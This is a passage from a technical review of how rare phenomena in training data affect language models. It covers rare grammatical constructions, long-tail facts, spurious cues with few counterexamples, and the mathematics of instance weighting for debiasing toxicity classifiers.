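Island effects restrict which phrases can move to the front of a question. English speakers accept "What did Ann say that Tom bought?" but not "What did Ann hear the rumour that Tom bought?" The models still performed near chance on such pairs after training on 10 million words, although by then they had learned most of what they would ever learn about determiners and nouns.

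Rarity and the distance between the linked words are both likely causes of the delay, but the experiment cannot separate them because it did not vary how often each construction appeared. Distance clearly matters, though. A simple model that uses only counts of five-word sequences scored 79.5% on irregular forms and 53.7% on islands, so irregular forms are easy partly because the necessary clue is nearby.

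Rarity does not explain the results for quantifiers either. One pair contrasts "Nobody ate more than two cookies" with the odd "Nobody ate at least two cookies". The words are common, yet training on 30,000 times as much text raised accuracy by only four points. The researchers suggest that the contrast may depend on pragmatic knowledge (how people use language in context), which is hard to learn from text.

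Rogers summarizes this study as showing that RoBERTa learned irregular verb forms from under 10 million words but struggled with island effects even after 30 billion. The first claim fits the table, but the second is too strong. Islands took far more text to learn than agreement did, but RoBERTa-base scored only about four points below humans on them, and Yian Zhang and colleagues describe only quantifiers as never effectively learned. Some of the 14-point improvement on islands between 1 billion and 30 billion words may also come from the kind of text, since RoBERTa-base's corpus included news and web pages, while the smaller models were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books.

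The models needed more pretraining data to learn facts than to learn most grammar. On a test with more than 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements about facts such as where a person was born, they usually improved fastest after 100 million words. This is probably because a model has to come across each fact separately, whereas every sentence with a subject and a verb is another example of agreement. When the team fine-tuned the models on five language-understanding tasks, most scores rose fastest after 1 billion words of pretraining data and were still rising at 30 billion.

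Repetition may be able to replace some of this text. In an earlier version of the paper, Yian Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Raffel and colleagues in which models trained on about 500 million words did about as well on such tasks as models trained on 34 billion. Every model in that study trained for the same number of steps, so those with less text repeated it many times.

### Learning a construction with its examples removed

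If a model had to learn each construction from its own examples, frequency would largely decide what it could learn. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested this with phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which the singular article "a" goes with a plural noun. Their corpus of 100 million words had 2,448 sentences with this construction, about 0.02% of the total. The experiment had four steps:

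1. Remove those sentences and repeat other text from the corpus, so that the amount of training stays the same.
2. Train a language model from scratch on the result, with three random seeds.
3. Give it 2,027 new examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable, each with four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days".
4. Count an answer as correct only if the good version scores higher than all four faulty ones.

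The score for a phrase is

(1/*n*) · log [ *p*(phrase given the preceding words) / *p*₀(phrase) ],

where *n* is the phrase's length and *p*₀ is the probability it would have if only the frequency of each word mattered. Dividing by *p*₀ prevents a phrase from scoring well just because its words are common.

Models trained on the full corpus were correct 70% of the time, compared with 47% for models trained without the construction. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A fairer figure is 20%, because a model that scored all five versions at random would rank the good one first one time in five. The 47% result is far above both figures.

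In a control experiment, the team replaced the construction with an unnatural, scrambled version, as in "five beautiful a days", and trained models on that corpus. These models scored only 37% on the scrambled version, despite seeing more than 2,000 examples of it. The models trained without the real construction had learned it better than these models learned the scrambled one.

To find out where this knowledge came from, Misra and Mahowald also removed more common constructions. Removing sentences that treat an amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time", made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine", which are more similar to the unseen phrases on the surface, had almost no effect. Removing a larger amount of random text did less harm than removing the sentences about amounts, so the loss of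 text alone doesn't explain the drop. Removing related constructions had less effect when the construction's own examples stayed in the corpus.

Varied wording also helped, and reweighting cannot supply it. When the team split the 2,448 examples into a half with varied wording and a half that reused the same words, models generally learned the construction better from the varied half.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a rare construction indirectly, but it covers only the form of one English construction. Meaning may be harder to learn. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reports that models trained on about as much text as a person encounters learn the form of "let alone" but not its meaning. In "He can't walk, let alone run," for example, the phrase implies that running is harder than walking. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026)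 cites evidence that very large models have a fairly nuanced understanding of a range of constructions, though most of that evidence comes from prompting closed models. The small-model results therefore don't show that current models generally fail on rare constructions.

### The case for choosing training data deliberately

Rogers argues that developers should make sure the data provide a strong enough signal for whatever a model needs to learn. One objection is that no dataset can do this for everything, because most phenomena are rare and increasing one phenomenon's share of a corpus reduces the share of others. Rogers accepts that perfection is impossible but argues that models can still be improved, and gives the example of a sentiment classifier that handles negation correctly and does not associate football fans with violence.

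Another objection is that better algorithms may solve the problem without changing the data. Rogers considers this an empirical question and expects the two approaches to complement each other. Even an algorithmic solution needs much of the same work, since researchers have to identify a rare phenomenon and collect test examples before they can tell whether a model handles it.

Misra and Mahowald's results make curation look more feasible, because developers may not need many examples of every rare construction if the corpus contains plenty of related ones. But they also make curation harder to plan, because few people would guess that "six months is a long time" helps a model learn "a beautiful five days", and removing such sentences for some other reason could unexpectedly impair that learning. Some developers have tried adding rare material during pretraining, which raises the question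 of what it displaces.

### Rarely mentioned facts in recent models

Corpora have grown enormously since RoBERTa. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the training text of OLMo, an open model, at 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A pattern that occurs once per million tokens would appear about 7.4 million times. Scarcity is therefore a much smaller problem for grammar than it used to be, but many facts appear far less often than once per million tokens. The same paper counted how often 2,000 people, places and other entities appeared in the corpus and found a few very common ones and a long tail of rare ones. *LMEnt* (2025) classifies 99.7% of the entities in Wikipedia as outside the most frequently mentioned group.

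The tail still causes problems for recent models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested three of them on 600 entities, divided into three groups by how many statements the database Wikidata has about each. It measured recall, the share of the known facts that the model produced, and precision, the share of the model's statements that were correct.

| Model | Recall, least popular | Recall, middle | Recall, most popular | Precision, least popular | Precision, most popular |
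|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% | 75.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% | 51.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 51.1% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.4 recalled fewer facts about obscure entities than about popular ones, but its statements about the obscure ones were almost as reliable. Popularity made little difference for Llama 4 Scout, which recalled few facts about any group.

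Accuracy fell more sharply in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which asked models for longer texts. GPT-5's factual accuracy scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for well-known entities and from 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones, possibly because a long text about an obscure subject requires more facts than the model has stored. Smaller Llama and Qwen models did worse, which the paper attributes to their limited capacity to store facts. But some of the gap may come from how the texts were checked, because these models' scores on rare entities in English rose when the check used more material from Wikipedia.

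Frequent mention of a subject can contribute to wrong answers as well as right ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted subjects by views of their Wikipedia pages. Correct answers rose from 5% for the least viewed subjects to 52% for the most viewed, but wrong answers that drew on real associations with the subject also rose, from 1% to 14%. A strong association can thus mislead a model about a famous subject much as a stereotype can mislead it about a group.

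These studies compare entities that differ in more than frequency, so they do not measure its effect exactly. Still, their results match what the loss calculation predicts. More common patterns helped models learn "a beautiful five days", but they do not reveal facts such as where an obscure person was born. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore lists remedies outside pretraining, such as letting the model look up documents before it answers.

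### A few hundred counterexamples

Rarity in the fine-tuning data causes a related problem. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on MNLI, a set of 393,000 sentence pairs in which shared words are a spurious cue that the second sentence follows from the first. Only 727 pairs (0.18%) are clear counterexamples, where the second sentence does not follow even though all its words appear in the first. The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs designed so that relying on word overlap gives wrong answers.

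A similar experiment used 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora, labelled for whether the two mean the same thing. The spurious cue is that both questions contain the same words. The training data had 247 counterexamples. The test set, PAWS, consists of pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
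| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helped a lot on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. To find out why it helped on HANS, Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of "no" pairs from MNLI, starting with those with the highest word overlap. After a 6.4% cut, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. Pretraining had therefore enabled the models to learn from the counterexamples in MNLI not to rely on word overlap, rather than giving them a general resistance to the cue beforehand.

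The types of counterexample in the training data also affected what the models learned. About 85% of the 727 pairs were of one type, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on that type in HANS, but 70.0% and 63.9% on two types with few training examples.

The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the pattern, and a few hundred can be plenty for one cue but far too few for another. Models trained directly on HANS examples soon reached 100% accuracy, while models trained on the same number of PAWS examples, almost 12,000, struggled to reach 90%. PAWS sentences are on average more than twice as long as HANS sentences and have more complex grammar.

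Rare examples also take longer to learn. On ordinary MNLI pairs, BERT's accuracy stopped improving after about five passes through the data, but on counterexamples it kept improving until about the tenth. Developers who stop training when average accuracy levels off will stop too early for the rare cases. Extra passes give the model more chances to learn from each counterexample, and weighting counterexamples more heavily is meant to have a similar effect.

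Training on several related datasets at once helped where counterexamples were scarcest, raising BERT-base's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. Most of the improvement therefore depended on less than 0.1% of the question pairs.

### Features that are easy or hard to extract

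A few counterexamples are enough for some patterns but not others. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that this depends on how easily the model can extract the right feature compared with the spurious cue. They varied the share of counterexamples in the training data from 0% to 50% and measured how often models still relied on the cue.

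They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the texts. A classifier trains on the first few labels, predicts the next batch, then trains on that batch too and predicts the one after it. Each batch requires a number of bits equal to the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities the classifier gave to the correct labels. For 1,000 yes-or-no labels, guessing every label at 50% takes 1,000 bits. A classifier that guesses the first 16 and then gives every correct label a probability of 99% takes 16 + 984 × 0.0145, or about 30 bits. A low MDL means the feature is easy to learn from few examples.

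The researchers' main measure was the ratio

MDL(spurious cue) / MDL(right feature),

which is above 1 when the right feature is the easier one.

The first experiment trained a small network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious cue was the presence of a 2 in the sequence. When the right feature was equally simple, the presence of a 1, the network stopped relying on the cue once 0.1% of the examples contradicted it. When the right feature was instead that the first number equalled the last, the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

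The team then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 to recognize grammatical sentences, using 20 artificial datasets that each combined a grammatical rule with a spurious cue. In one dataset, verbs had to agree with their subjects, but every grammatical training sentence also had a singular noun just before the verb, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman." A model could succeed in training by checking only for that singular noun, but it would then wrongly accept "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman."

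Lovering and colleagues report that models did better across all shares of counterexamples when the right feature was easier to extract relative to the cue, with correlations from 0.57 for T5 to 0.83 for RoBERTa. When the right feature was the easier of the two, models tended to use it even if no training example contradicted the cue. They needed many counterexamples when it was much harder to extract, although they could learn it when trained on it alone.

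This strongly supports the hypothesis for simple, artificial sentences, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not show causation. Showing causation would require making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and checking whether the model then needs fewer counterexamples.

The amount of pretraining text seems to affect which features a model prefers. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt, Yian Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa models on data in which a grammatical feature and a superficial one predicted the label equally well. The models could recognize many grammatical features after little pretraining, but began to prefer them only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Yian Zhang and colleagues measured MDL across the same range of corpus sizes and did not find the late improvement that would be expected if extractability explained this shift.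 They used frozen models, whereas Lovering and colleagues let every weight change, which may account for the difference.

### How rare counterexamples let a corpus bias persist

A demographic bias can meet both conditions under which models keep relying on a spurious cue. In the toxic-comment data, the cue is a single word, "gay", while the right feature, whether the comment attacks someone, often depends on the whole sentence. The roughly 370 harmless comments containing the word make up 0.23% of the collection, close to the 0.18% of MNLI examples that are clear counterexamples. Pretraining on web text probably makes the cue stronger. Fine-tuning should therefore weaken the bias without removing it. This is an inference from the results of Tu and colleagues and Lovering and colleagues, neither of whom tested identity terms.

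If the fine-tuning data never mention a term, the mathematics of a simple classifier shows what happens. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, analysed logistic regression, which gives each input feature a weight and predicts from the weighted sum. For an example with features *x* and label *y* (1 or −1), the loss is log(1 + e^(−*y w*·*x*)), and one training step with learning rate η changes the weights by

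Δ*w* = η · *y x* / (1 + e^(*y w*·*x*)).

This change is always a multiple of *x*. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, such as a count of a word that never appears, its weight never moves. More generally, the researchers prove that training with a suitable learning rate ends at

*w*(final) = *w*(data) + the part of *w*(initial) at right angles to all the data,

provided the loss has a minimum. The fine-tuning data completely determine the classifier's behaviour on inputs like those in the data, and pretraining determines the rest.

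Suppose a pretrained classifier has a weight of 2 on "gay" and 1.5 on "lesbian", both counting towards "toxic". If the fine-tuning data contain balanced comments with "gay" and none with "lesbian", training can reduce the first weight to about 0 but leaves the second at 1.5. But in a language model, related words share parts of the network, so fine-tuning on one can change predictions for the other. The proxy words in Panda and colleagues' experiment show that such changes can also make predictions worse.

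Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether the principle holds in large image models. Pretraining made models more robust to kinds of images missing from the fine-tuning data, such as upside-down pictures, but it gave almost no extra protection when the fine-tuning data had a misleading correlation, such as a colour tint that went with particular labels. They conclude that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining does not correct biases in a dataset.

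That seems to conflict with the improvement on HANS. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count only improvements beyond what a model's higher ordinary accuracy would predict, but this does not resolve the conflict, because higher ordinary accuracy does not always improve HANS scores. Tu and colleagues list a model without pretraining that scored 78.1% on MNLI, ten points above BERT without pretraining, but only 49.1% on HANS. A better explanation may be that logistic regression has fixed features, whereas pretraining a deep network can make the right feature easier to extract, so the network learns more from a few counterexamples. HANS sentences also come from templates and look unlike most of MNLI, so the test partly measures how well models handle unfamiliar text, which pretraining improves.

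Both teams' results suggest that improving the fine-tuning data helps more than adding to it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model to recognize hair colour using just 64 photographs, balanced to remove the bias in the larger collection they were drawn from. This model was more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole collection. The approach depends on finding enough counterexamples to balance the data, which is hardest for the groups and terms that appear least often.

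## The mathematics of instance weighting and its limits in large networks

When counterexamples are too rare to build a balanced dataset from, developers can give the existing ones more weight during training. Under certain assumptions, a simple formula gives the right weight for each example. But if a network is large enough to classify every training example correctly, the weights may have almost no effect by the end of a long training run.

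### Deriving the weights

Guanhua Zhang and colleagues treat the biased dataset, *P*, as an uneven selection from a fairer distribution, *Q*. Each comment has a text *x*, a label *y* (toxic or harmless) and identity information *z*, such as the identity terms it contains. The derivation needs four assumptions:

1. The biased dataset consists of examples from *Q* that passed some kind of selection.
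2. In *Q*, the label does not depend on the identity information, so comments with "gay" are toxic exactly as often as other comments.
3. An example's chance of selection depends only on its label and identity information, not on the rest of the text, and is never zero.
4. Selection does not change how common each identity term is.

The rules of probability split each distribution into three factors:

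*P*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *P*(*z*) · *P*(*y*|*z*) · *P*(*x*|*y*, *z*)

*Q*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *Q*(*z*) · *Q*(*y*|*z*) · *Q*(*x*|*y*, *z*)

The first factors are equal by assumption 4. The last factors are equal by assumptions 1 and 3, because selection does not favour any text over another with the same label and identity information. By assumption 2, *Q*(*y*|*z*) is simply *Q*(*y*). Dividing the second line by the first therefore gives the weight:

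*w* = *Q*(*x*, *y*, *z*) / *P*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *Q*(*y*) / *P*(*y*|*z*)

The expected weighted loss on the biased data is then

Σ *P* · *w* · loss = Σ *P* · (*Q*/*P*) · loss = Σ *Q* · loss,

which is the ordinary expected loss under *Q*. This holds for any classifier and any loss function, but only on average, so a small dataset can still give a poor estimate.

Assumption 2 describes a goal rather than a fact, since people may really use "gay" in abuse more often than other identity terms. If the label is independent of the identity term, as the goal requires, a classifier with the same error rates for every term also flags comments with each term equally often, and its flags are equally likely to be correct. If comments with some terms are toxic more often than comments with others, no useful classifier can meet all three standards.

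Assumption 4 matters less because, if it fails, the weights still give the right probability that a particular text is toxic, and only the mix of texts differs from *Q*. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, that difference would not affect what the classifier learns.

The method has four steps:

1. Record *z* for each comment. For the toxic-comment collection, the team used the identity terms in the comment and its length.
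2. Split the data into several parts. For each part, train a simple classifier on the other parts to predict the label from *z* alone, and use its predictions as *P*(*y*|*z*).
3. Set *Q*(*y*) to the overall share of each label and calculate the weights.
4. Train and validate the real classifier with these weights.

The cross-prediction in step 2 prevents a comment's own label from influencing its weight. Some combinations of terms and length occur only once, so a classifier trained on the comment could memorize its label and set *P*(*y*|*z*) to 1. If it did this for every comment, all toxic comments would get the weight 0.096 and all harmless ones 0.904, whatever terms they contained, and the link between term and label would remain.

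### A worked example and its cost in data

Of the 868 comments containing "gay", 498 are toxic (57.4%), compared with 9.6% of all comments. The weights are

- toxic: 0.096 / 0.574 = 0.17
- harmless: 0.904 / 0.426 = 2.12.

The 498 toxic comments now count as 83 and the 370 harmless ones as 785. The total is still 868, but the toxic share is 9.6%.

Unequal weights have a cost, because averages then depend mainly on the heavily weighted examples. The effective sample size measures this cost. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average, assuming that all examples are equally variable:

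*n*(effective) = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

For "gay", the effective sample size is 868² / (498 × 0.17² + 370 × 2.12²), or about 449, slightly more than half the actual 868 comments.

The table applies the same formulas to the five terms for which Guanhua Zhang and colleagues list counts. It treats each term separately and ignores comment length.

| Identity term | Comments | Toxic share | Weight if toxic | Weight if harmless | Effective sample size |
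|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 868 | 57.4% | 0.17 | 2.12 | 449 |
| homosexual | 202 | 34.4% | 0.28 | 1.38 | 159 |
| Mexican | 116 | 21.6% | 0.44 | 1.15 | 107 |
| blind | 257 | 14.8% | 0.65 | 1.06 | 252 |
| black | 1,123 | 13.1% | 0.73 | 1.04 | 1,111 |

The proportion of the effective sample size lost depends on how lopsided the labels are, not on how common the term is. If only three of 100 comments containing a term were harmless, each of the three would get a weight of about 30, and the effective sample size would be less than 4.

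Checking the weighted data before training is worthwhile because weighting can leave some of the bias in place. In Jigsaw Toxicity, a collection of 1.8 million comments, "gay" appeared in 1.29% of toxic comments and 0.35% of all comments. Weighting brought these figures to 0.39% and 0.34%. But "white" still appeared in 2.89% of toxic comments and 2.14% of all comments, and the gap for "old" did not shrink. One likely reason is that the team took *z* from the identity labels supplied with this dataset, which need not match the words in a comment.

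### When selection depends on the rest of the text

Assumption 3 is the most fragile. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore selection by topic and domain, yet most collections come from particular websites and cover some topics far more than others. If selection also depends on the text, the correct weight is

[*Q*(*y*) / *P*(*y*|*z*)] · [*Q*(*x*|*y*, *z*) / *P*(*x*|*y*, *z*)].

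The method supplies only the first factor. The second requires knowing which texts are missing, and the biased dataset does not contain that information.

Suppose that half of the harmless comments with "gay" in the fairer distribution are self-descriptions, but only 20 of the 370 in the dataset are. All 370 get the weight 2.12, so self-descriptions still make up only 5% of the weighted harmless comments. The weighted share of toxic comments is exactly right, but the classifier has little evidence about the comments it is most likely to misjudge. Similarly, in the occupation experiment by Steed and colleagues, equal numbers of men's and women's biographies did not make their wording equally easy to classify.

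If annotators marked harmless comments as toxic because they contained "gay", the bias came from the labels rather than from selection. The weights reduce the influence of these comments but do not correct the labels.

Members of the same team had studied selection bias in the Quora question pairs in an earlier paper, *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (Guanhua Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019). Without using the text, they could predict whether two questions had the same meaning with 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. They used only how often each question appeared in the dataset and how many other questions had been paired with both. They considered it very difficult to remove all the bias, because nobody knows the labels of the pairs that were never selected. Their weights instead made the label independent of these known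 clues. Weights based on identity terms are limited in the same way, because they leave in any correlation that nobody has listed.

### Why weights fade in large networks

Instance weights matter most when a model cannot fit every training example. A straight line cannot pass through every point on a curve, so the weights determine which points it misses by the most. A large network can often classify every training example correctly, so it does not have to make this compromise.

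The logistic loss shows what happens next. Let *m* be an example's margin, which is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The weighted loss is *w* · log(1 + e^(−*m*)), and for large margins this is approximately

*w* · e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − ln *w*)).

A weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting the constant ln *w* from the margin. For harmless and toxic comments containing the word "gay", these constants differ by about 2.5, which is large when margins are around 3 but negligible when they are around 300. On separable data, which the model can classify perfectly, margins keep growing because the logistic loss never reaches zero.

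An example with two comments shows how slowly the effect fades. Put a toxic comment at *x* = 1 and a harmless one at *x* = −1, and let the model calculate the score *ax* + *b*, where a positive score means "toxic". The boundary between the two labels is at −*b*/*a*. If training starts from *a* = *b* = 0, takes very small steps and uses the approximate loss *w* · e^(−*m*), then after time *t*

*a* = ½ [ln(1 + 2*w*₁*t*) + ln(1 + 2*w*₂*t*)]

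*b* = ½ [ln(1 + 2*w*₁*t*) − ln(1 + 2*w*₂*t*)],

where *w*₁ is the toxic comment's weight and *w*₂ the harmless one's. With equal weights, the boundary always stays at 0, midway between the comments. With weights of 0.17 and 2.12, it starts much closer to the toxic comment, so the model calls more of the space harmless. It is at 0.70 when *t* = 1, at 0.44 when *t* = 10, at 0.26 when *t* = 100 and at 0.09 when *t* = 1,000,000.

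The same thing happens with any number of features. Gradient descent on separable data tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. This boundary depends on where the examples lie and how they are labelled, but not on their weights, as long as every weight is positive. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that the distance from this limit shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps, and that the weights affect only the constant. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of steps. If the data are not separable, the weights change the final solution.

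### Evidence from image classifiers and BERT

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of instance weights fades in nonlinear networks. They trained an image classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly influenced how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights had no clear effect on that number. The same was true when they deliberately mislabeled 5% of the training images, because the network could memorize those too.

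They also report that networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, slightly more than the 78% for networks that differed only in random seed. This comparison understates the effect of the weights, because the first figure compares majority votes over nine networks, which removes much of the random variation that the second figure includes.

The effect of the weights also faded in BERT fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT classified as paraphrases took more than 100 passes over the training data to settle, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

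Fading weights can do harm. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that larger networks can do much worse on rare groups than smaller ones trained with the same weights. They trained networks of different widths to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender was a spurious cue because few of the blond people were men. They weighted each combination of hair colour and gender by the inverse of its frequency. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new photographs. In the widest networks, this error rose above 60%, even though their average error was lower and they classified every training photograph correctly.

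They attribute this to the number of examples a network must memorize. Suppose that 300 of 3,000 training examples contradict a spurious cue, and that the right feature is noisy and gives the wrong answer for 30% of all examples. A network that uses the cue must memorize 300 exceptions, while one that uses the right feature must memorize 900. The maximum-margin solution is also the one that fits the data with the smallest parameters (the network's internal weights), and each memorized example makes the parameters larger. Training therefore favours the cue. Instance weights do not help because they leave the number of exceptions unchanged.

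The researchers proved a version of this argument for a linear model, in which the worst-group error is at least two-thirds. The proof requires at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples to agree with the cue, a higher proportion than in the datasets in this research. In their simulations, however, larger models already did worse on the rare groups when 90% of examples agreed with the cue.

### A proof that covers changing weights

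Some methods adjust the weights during training, for instance by increasing them for whichever group currently has the highest loss. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this does not avoid the problem for a broad class of methods, called generalized reweighting. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.

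The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more features than training examples. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one such total change fits every label. Any training method that reduces the loss to zero therefore ends at the same parameters, however it weights the examples. The same geometry explains Cohen-Wang and colleagues' result that fine-tuning leaves a linear model unchanged in directions that the fine-tuning data do not cover.

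Zhai and colleagues proved that, for neural networks trained with squared loss, the difference between weighted and unweighted training disappears as the width grows, provided the instance weights settle at positive values. With logistic loss, they proved the same result for linear models but could not extend the proof to unregularized neural networks, because the parameters grow without limit.

These proofs assume very long training and cover wide networks whose internal features barely change as they learn. Fine-tuning may change a language model's features much more. Still, if a pretrained model's final solution after fine-tuning depends on the training examples and the starting point but not on the instance weights, a better starting point can help even when reweighting cannot. A biased starting point can also leave traces that no choice of instance weights removes.

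### Stopping early

The simplest way to keep the effect of the weights is to stop before it fades. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, analysed what weights do in this early period. In their model, half of the classes are common and half are rare, with *R* times as many examples in each common class. A network learns to tell the common classes apart first, then to separate common from rare, and finally to tell the rare classes apart. The time it takes to learn a distinction is

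*T* = 1 / (σλ),

where σ measures how prominent the distinction is in the data and λ comes from the weights. Without weights, σ is √*R* times larger for the common classes. If one class has 10 times as many examples as another, the last distinction therefore takes about 3.2 times as long to learn as the first. With weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency, it takes only 1.13 times as long, and never more than 1.41 times, however large *R* is. The formula also implies that weights proportional to one over the frequency itself would overcorrect, so that the network would learn the common classes last.

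Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same order in a small network trained on handwritten digits, with 100 images for each of two digits and 10 for each of two others. The network took until about step 183 to tell the rare digits apart without weights, but had learned all the distinctions by about step 70 with them. Their theory uses squared loss and leaves out the input texts or images, so it explains why weights help early, but a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop.

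### Regularization, other losses and smaller datasets

L2 regularization penalizes large parameters, which stops margins from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect of weights, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not. A small replication on images, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same difference. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of the weights then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, which there is no obvious way to choose. The penalty also has to be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably less well. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a regularized wide network with squared loss still brings its training loss below a small value ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at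 most an amount proportional to √ε.

Another option is to change the loss function. An ordinary weight subtracts a constant from the margin, which becomes irrelevant as margins grow. Multiplying the margin by a different number for each group has a lasting effect. In the example with two comments, halving the harmless comment's margin inside the loss makes the boundary settle at 1/3 instead of 0. Zhai and colleagues cite several losses for rare classes that include such a factor. They also cite a loss that falls like 1/*m*^α instead of e^(−*m*). Ordinary weights keep their influence under this loss. With α = 1 and weights of 0.17 and 2.12, the boundary in the example would settle at about 0.40. The proofs for this loss cover linear classifiers.

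Subsampling discards examples from common groups until the groups are balanced. It works where weights fail because it changes how much a network has to memorize. In the example with 3,000 training examples, suppose we kept all 300 counterexamples and 300 of the others. A network that relied on the cue would then have to memorize 300 exceptions, while one that relied on the right feature would have to memorize only about 180. When Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues subsampled the celebrity photographs, they kept only 3.4% of the data, and a large network's worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with the 25.6% mentioned above for the best network trained with weights. The two networks had almost the same average error.

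For comments containing "gay", subsampling to a toxic share of 9.6% would keep all 370 harmless comments and 39 of the toxic ones. That total of 409 is only 40 fewer than the effective sample size of 449 under weighting. But the classifier would not be trained on the other 459 toxic comments, which may include kinds of abuse that the 39 do not.

### Retraining only the last layer

Weights can also keep their effect if most of the network is frozen. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies retraining only a network's final layer on new data. When that layer has fewer features than training examples, it often cannot classify every example correctly, so the weights affect which ones it gets right.

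They found that the usual weight, the ratio of the two class frequencies, is too small. Let π be the share of the rare class and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. For squared loss and bell-shaped data, the weight on the rare class that gives both classes the same error is

ρ = *r* + (*r* − 1) · δ / (2π − δ), where *r* = (1 − π)/π.

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, *r* is 4 but the best weight is 7. If δ is 2π or more, no weight can equalize the errors. Weighting also does better than subsampling here because it uses all the data. In one simulated setting with a 20% rare class, five examples per feature and fairly well-separated classes, the formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% for weighting and 9.1% for subsampling.

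This is close to the case of a small classifier on a frozen encoder, such as the one Haoran Zhang and colleagues used for hospital notes. The correction hardly matters with a large dataset. The toxic-comment collection has 159,686 comments, 9.6% of them toxic, and the base version of BERT produces 768 numbers for each text, so the correction would raise the weight on toxic comments only from 9.4 to 9.6. With a few thousand examples, the correction could matter a lot. Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula only on images, where it usually came closer to the best weight than the simple ratio did. They also had to estimate how many features the classifier used, and their estimates were two or three, far fewer than the network produced.

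### Short fine-tuning runs

Most fine-tuning of pretrained language models stops long before the theoretical limit. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After a short run, the model correctly classified 91.5% of its training examples and 78.6% of those in the worst-performing group. After training to convergence, both figures were 99.9%. A short run therefore leaves many errors for weights to influence, and early stopping is the remedy that best fits normal practice.

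Strong L2 regularization is less promising for fine-tuning. In the same study, it helped the image networks considerably when combined with group DRO, which keeps shifting weight to the group with the highest loss. But for BERT, stronger penalties gave similar or worse results on the worst-performing group.

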